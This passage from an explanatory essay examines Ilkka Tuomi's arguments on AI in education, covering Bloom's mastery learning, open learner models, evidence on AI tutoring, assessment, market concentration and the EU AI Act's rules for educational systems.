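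The report's assessment of programming is now out of date. Tuomi and colleagues wrote that fully automated program generation was "still a challenge", which was fair in 2023, and they noted that AI could already beat highly skilled programmers in some cases. By September 2026 Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. The amount of code is a poor measure of its value, since a good program may be shorter than a bad one, but a system that only helped with typing could not produce such figures.

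A computer can test whether a program works, but not whether it was worth writing. Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line, so they need to know enough to notice when a program passes its tests but does the wrong thing. In Leont'ev's terms, AI has taken over most of the operations and is starting to take over the acts. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

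## What does he conclude for schools and for policy?

As AI takes over more routine work, Tuomi wants schools to ask first what their pupils should become able to do, and only then how AI might help. He thinks using AI to teach the same curriculum faster is the wrong place to start.

### Bloom and the personal tutor

The approach he argues against owes much to the American educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. In an ordinary class, everyone spends the same time on fractions and then moves on, whether or not they have understood. In Bloom's method, mastery learning, the teacher sets clear objectives, gives a short test and uses each pupil's mistakes to decide what help to give. One pupil may get a diagram and another more practice, and then both try again. The aim is for nearly everyone to reach the same objectives, so that differences in ability and background matter less.

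In 1984 Bloom claimed that the average pupil with a personal tutor scored about two standard deviations above the average of a conventional class. (The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average.) If the class averages 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, the average tutored pupil gets 80, which is higher than about 98% of the class if the scores follow a bell curve. Few schools can afford a tutor for every pupil, so Bloom looked for group methods that would work as well. He called the task of finding them the "2 sigma problem", after the symbol for the standard deviation. Tuomi writes in *Beyond Mastery* that much of the research on AI in education has been an attempt to solve it.

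Tuomi does not blame Bloom for the crudest versions of the method. He quotes the education researcher Thomas Guskey, who complained that some early programmes taught only low-level skills in tiny segments. Bloom's objectives could include creativity and analysis, and he let teachers decide what pupils should master, but all pupils worked towards the same objectives.

### Efficient at what?

Efficiency means getting more of a desired result from the same time or money, so somebody must first decide which result is desired. Suppose a class needs five lessons to learn to add fractions, and a tutoring program gets the same test scores in three. The school seems to have saved two lessons. But in the old lessons the pupils may also have explained their methods to one another and argued about who was right. A school that counts only test scores would consider that time wasted, but one that also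 wants children to learn to argue would have lost practice that the scores don't measure.

Tuomi takes his list of the purposes of education from the theorist Gert Biesta. Education qualifies people to do certain things, brings them into existing traditions and ways of life, and helps them to exist as persons in their own right. A fractions test measures a small part of the first purpose. Tuomi therefore proposes to personalise the outcomes of education, not just the route to a common outcome. In his August 2025 interview with the "la Caixa" Foundation, he called the hope that AI will revolutionise education through personalised learning "outdated", because it rests on the idea that education moves the contents of a book into a student's mind.

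This objection has little force for some subjects. Almost everyone agrees that children should learn to read, and a child who cannot read will struggle to pursue her own goals. If a program teaches reading faster, the school can spend the time saved on something else. In their 2023 JRC report, Tuomi and colleagues accept that mastering content is important, but they give it an auxiliary role.

With personal outcomes, a school could also decide that algebra is not for a cleaner's child, a risk that Bloom's shared objectives were meant to prevent. A ten-year-old who has never done algebra cannot judge this for herself either, because she cannot know whether she would value it. A common minimum, with room for personal goals beyond it, would avoid much of this danger, though it is less radical than Tuomi's proposal.

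He also warns that unless people negotiate the aims of education politically, tools for efficiency will become instruments of "totalitarianism, hegemony, and technological colonialism". This exaggerates the danger in countries where elected governments set the curriculum. A milder version is more convincing. A program that awards points for speed makes speed an aim of the lesson, even if no parliament or teacher chose it.

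### Agency and open learner models

Tuomi proposes agency as the main aim of education. He follows the economist Amartya Sen, who judged social progress by how far people are actually able to do and be what they have reason to value. Two pupils may have the same laptop and lessons, yet only one may be able to use them for something she cares about. Tuomi and colleagues consider agency a more lasting aim than particular skills, many of which depend on current technology. The EU's classification of skills and occupations already defines more than 13,000 skills.

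Their best example of a tool that supports agency is the open learner model. Many tutoring programs keep a learner model, an estimate of what the pupil knows, and use it to choose the next exercise. Pupils usually cannot see this model, but since the 1990s researchers have experimented with open ones, which pupils can see and sometimes change.

A common way to build such a model is knowledge tracing, which treats a skill as either known or unknown and estimates the probability that the pupil knows it. In a simple version it could work like this:

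1. The program starts with a probability of 0.4 that a girl can add fractions. It assumes that a pupil with the skill answers correctly 90% of the time, and that a pupil without it guesses correctly 20% of the time.
2. She gives a correct answer. The new probability is (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75.
3. A closed system might now move on to the next topic. In an open one she sees the estimate and the answer behind it, and she can object that she guessed.
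4. The program gives her another exercise, and she gets it wrong. The probability falls to (0.75 × 0.1) / (0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.8), or about 0.27, so she returns to fractions and knows why.

The girl has practised both adding fractions and judging what she knows. Tuomi and colleagues think the second is the more important gain. They note that Vygotsky and the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget both saw growing control over one's own thinking as a mark of intellectual development. If the girl can also change the record, she has some power over the machine instead of just doing the exercises it selects.

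But an open record does not give her a say in the goal, which is still to add fractions. The list of skills may also stop fitting her once she sees that 3/4 is the same as 3 divided by 4, because fractions and division are then no longer separate topics for her. Tuomi describes learning more generally as a change in the concepts through which someone knows the world. A large language model could discuss such a discovery with her in ordinary words, which the simple program cannot do. But anyone can check the four steps above, and a language model's estimate is harder to check.

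### Competences that may be hard to teach

The girl can benefit from such a record only if she is willing to look at her mistakes and keep going. Tuomi calls persistence and self-regulation non-epistemic competences, and education policy increasingly asks schools to develop them. He warns that many of them are rooted in personality. Research suggests that psychologists can sort people by them at a very early age, and it is unclear how far teaching can change them in schoolchildren.

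They also fit badly with mastery learning. A teacher can correct a wrong sum, but it isn't obvious what the maximum amount of conscientiousness would be, or that correcting pupils' errors makes them creative. More persistence isn't always better either, since it can keep a pupil using a method that won't work.

This is awkward for Tuomi because agency depends on some of the competences he thinks may be hard to teach. He answers that AI could make up for what a pupil lacks. A spell-checker helps a dyslexic pupil write without curing her dyslexia. Similarly, a program could divide a long project into steps for a boy who loses track of his plans, and remind him of each step. Tuomi and colleagues suggest that researchers should study the learner and the technology together.

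On Sen's view the boy gains something, since he can now finish projects that matter to him. But he can do this only while he has the program, and its provider may change it, raise its price or withdraw it. If the program gradually gave him less help, as a good teacher would, he might depend on it less. But if Tuomi is right about personality, it is uncertain whether he could manage without it.

### What studies of learning gains can show

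Supporters of AI tutoring can reply that pupils who use it often score higher. Suppose researchers randomly divide 200 pupils into two groups, and only one group uses an AI tutor for eight weeks. On a final test without AI, this group averages 66 points and the other 60. If the standard deviation is 15, the effect is 6 / 15 = 0.4 standard deviations, so the average pupil with the tutor does better than about 66% of pupils without it. Because the groups were chosen at random, the researchers have good reason to attribute the difference to the tutor, as long as the groups are large enough and the test is fair.

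Real studies are often harder to interpret. If pupils are allowed to use AI during the final test, their scores show what they can do with AI, not what they have learned. An immediate test also cannot show what they will remember in a year. Microsoft (2025), which sells AI tools, makes a related distinction in a review of research on generative AI in formal education. It says industry first valued language models mainly for productivity, whereas teachers have other priorities, such as critical thinking.

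Tuomi reviewed the debate in 2025 in an article for the *European Journal of Education Policy and Practice*. In *What counts as evidence in AI & ED*, he grants that studies suggest some positive effects, but he finds so many methodological and conceptual problems that he thinks the existing evidence should not guide policy or practice. He argues that the belief that personalised AI will revolutionise education comes partly from a confusion about method, which he calls the "Bloomian paradox". Digital Watch's *AI in education reveals a critical evidence gap* describes research with similar conclusions. The reported gains shrink substantially after correction and may be negligible, and no level of education, subject or type of AI shows consistent benefits.

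Still, his conclusion seems too strong. Schools have to decide whether to buy these programs, and weak evidence is usually a better guide than a vendor's claims. If weak evidence should not guide practice, schools also have no more reason to adopt tools meant to support student agency, such as open learner models, than ordinary tutoring programs.

Better experiments would not settle Tuomi's main question, however. A trial can show that an AI tutor raises algebra scores by 0.4 standard deviations, but not how much algebra is worth compared with music or debating. Researchers could also measure whether pupils later choose harder problems, notice their own mistakes or continue to study when nobody makes them. These are partial measures of agency, so they would help test Tuomi's alternative and could produce evidence against it.

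Measuring agency is difficult. In a keynote in February 2024, Tuomi showed estimates of how different technologies affect it. In the audience chat, which the University of Tartu's *Critical Studies of Artificial Intelligence and Education* preserves, one listener praised his way of making the concept measurable. Two others asked where the estimates came from, and one of them wondered whether people had reported their own agency.

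### Homework, grades and certificates

Tuomi and colleagues expect AI to shift assessment from summative to formative. Summative assessment certifies what people have learned and ranks them, while formative assessment gives them feedback to help them improve. ChatGPT made this distinction urgent. In an anonymous poll at Stanford University in January 2023, almost a fifth of students said they had used it in their final exams.

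Tuomi and colleagues warn schools against automating all marking of homework, because a teacher who marks thirty essays also learns who is confused, who has lost interest and what she explained badly. If she sees only the scores, she loses information she needs for the next lesson. They are more favourable to AI that gives students feedback while they work. They also expect automated essay scoring to improve quickly, since developers can train a language model on human judgments of how persuasive or specific an argument is.

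In the 2025 interview, Tuomi predicted that teachers would stop grading homework to check whether students had absorbed the material. They would instead assign it to involve students in learning, as he says teachers in the Nordic countries already do. Students would then have much less reason to cheat, though they could still be tempted to skip the work.

In *Beyond Mastery*, Tuomi doubted that society-wide qualification systems would stay relevant, because he expected knowledge and expertise to be widely available. In the later interview, he listed certification among the functions of education and gave pilots, engineers and doctors as examples. The later view is easier to defend, because passengers need to know that the pilot can land the plane if the automatic system fails, and they can't learn that from feedback on the pilot's homework. Schools and universities can drop many grades, but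 they will still need supervised tests for some professions.

### Dependence on a few companies

Tuomi said in the interview that teachers have very little agency over AI because large companies control it. Elected governments used to decide what children should learn, but he believes this democratic process has "broken down" and people now feel they must adapt to whatever the companies produce. He wants teachers to have time to learn the basics, which he thinks takes about a week, and to help design alternatives.

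"Broken down" is again too strong, since a ministry can still ban a chatbot or rewrite an exam. But the dependence on global platforms is real. In 2023, Tuomi and colleagues thought these platforms probably already had more data about students than teachers or policymakers did.

Tuomi and colleagues considered two futures for the AI market. A few very large firms might dominate it, or technical obstacles might slow the leaders and let smaller firms catch up. For the first, they cited a fundraising document in which Anthropic argued that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. But smaller developers could keep up more cheaply by adapting a large firm's model. Tuomi and colleagues described how university researchers took LLaMA, an open model from Meta, and trained it further for about $300. The resulting model, Vicuna, reached about 90%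 of ChatGPT's performance when GPT-4 compared their answers. However, the $300 did not include the cost of LLaMA, and other research suggested that such cheap derivatives have important limitations that only larger models can overcome. Small developers could also keep up this way only as long as a large firm let them use its model.

Tuomi and colleagues also suggested that governments might help pay for models, for example in small European languages that commercial developers could neglect. Open models make this more practical. They cited an estimate of $8 million for the computing needed to train Google's PaLM, a large model of the time. In a country with 500,000 pupils, this is $16 per pupil. The full cost is much higher, because developers also have to collect data and train several trial versions. Such a country could not afford to compete with the leading developers, since the $5 billion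 that Anthropic said it might need would come to $10,000 per pupil. But a government could take an existing open model and train it further on Finnish or Estonian text. It would still need computers to run the model, and it would inherit some of the original developer's choices.

Tuomi and colleagues also want schools to consider energy use. A large group of researchers built the open model BLOOM in 2022, using 384 processors for three and a half months. If each processor drew 400 watts, together they used nearly 400,000 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a hundred European households use in a year. This is small for a model that thousands of schools could share, but the leading models need far more computing, and models also use energy each time they answer. A school does not need a large language model just to drill multiplication tables.

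### More than "high-risk"?

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans some uses and allows high-risk ones only under conditions such as human oversight. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* lists AI for deciding admissions and for evaluating learning outcomes among the high-risk uses in education. Slides from Media & Learning (2026) also list systems that assess what level of education someone should receive and systems that watch for cheating in tests.

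While the EU was still negotiating the Act, Tuomi asked whether this category was strict enough for AI that models social and emotional skills. Tuomi (2022), in *Artificial intelligence, 21st century competences, and socio-emotional learning in education*, proposed a moratorium on the use of data about non-epistemic competences in machine learning until people better understood the effects on society. A pupil can learn from a low mark in fractions what to practise, but if personality is hard to change, a low score for persistence at the age of seven might follow him for years.

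The Act partly matches Tuomi's position. *Teaching without emotions* explains that the Act prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in educational institutions, from nurseries to universities. For example, a school may not use a camera to detect bored faces. But the ban is much narrower than Tuomi's moratorium. A program that rates persistence by how long a pupil works on a problem does not infer an emotion from the pupil's face or voice. If the school uses the rating to evaluate the pupil or steer his learning, the program probably counts as high-risk, which means the school may use it under conditions.

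Tuomi's proposals are in tension here. Eight months after he called for the moratorium, he wrote in *Beyond Mastery* that future systems should model the learner's non-epistemic competences and how they develop, so that AI can support these competences. A program cannot easily help a boy who gives up too soon unless it has some record of when he gives up. One solution would be to keep that record for the boy and his teacher, and not use it to train models or compare him with others. This would fit the idea of an open learner model, but it would give developers less data for improving the program.

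The Act's conditions for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (Cuatrecasas, 2026) reports that the law postponing them appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. Until December 2027, a school can therefore use a stand-alone program that scores children's persistence without the Act's high-risk safeguards, although data-protection law still applies. The law that postponed the conditions also softened the Act's requirement on AI literacy, which Tuomi considers essential for teachers.
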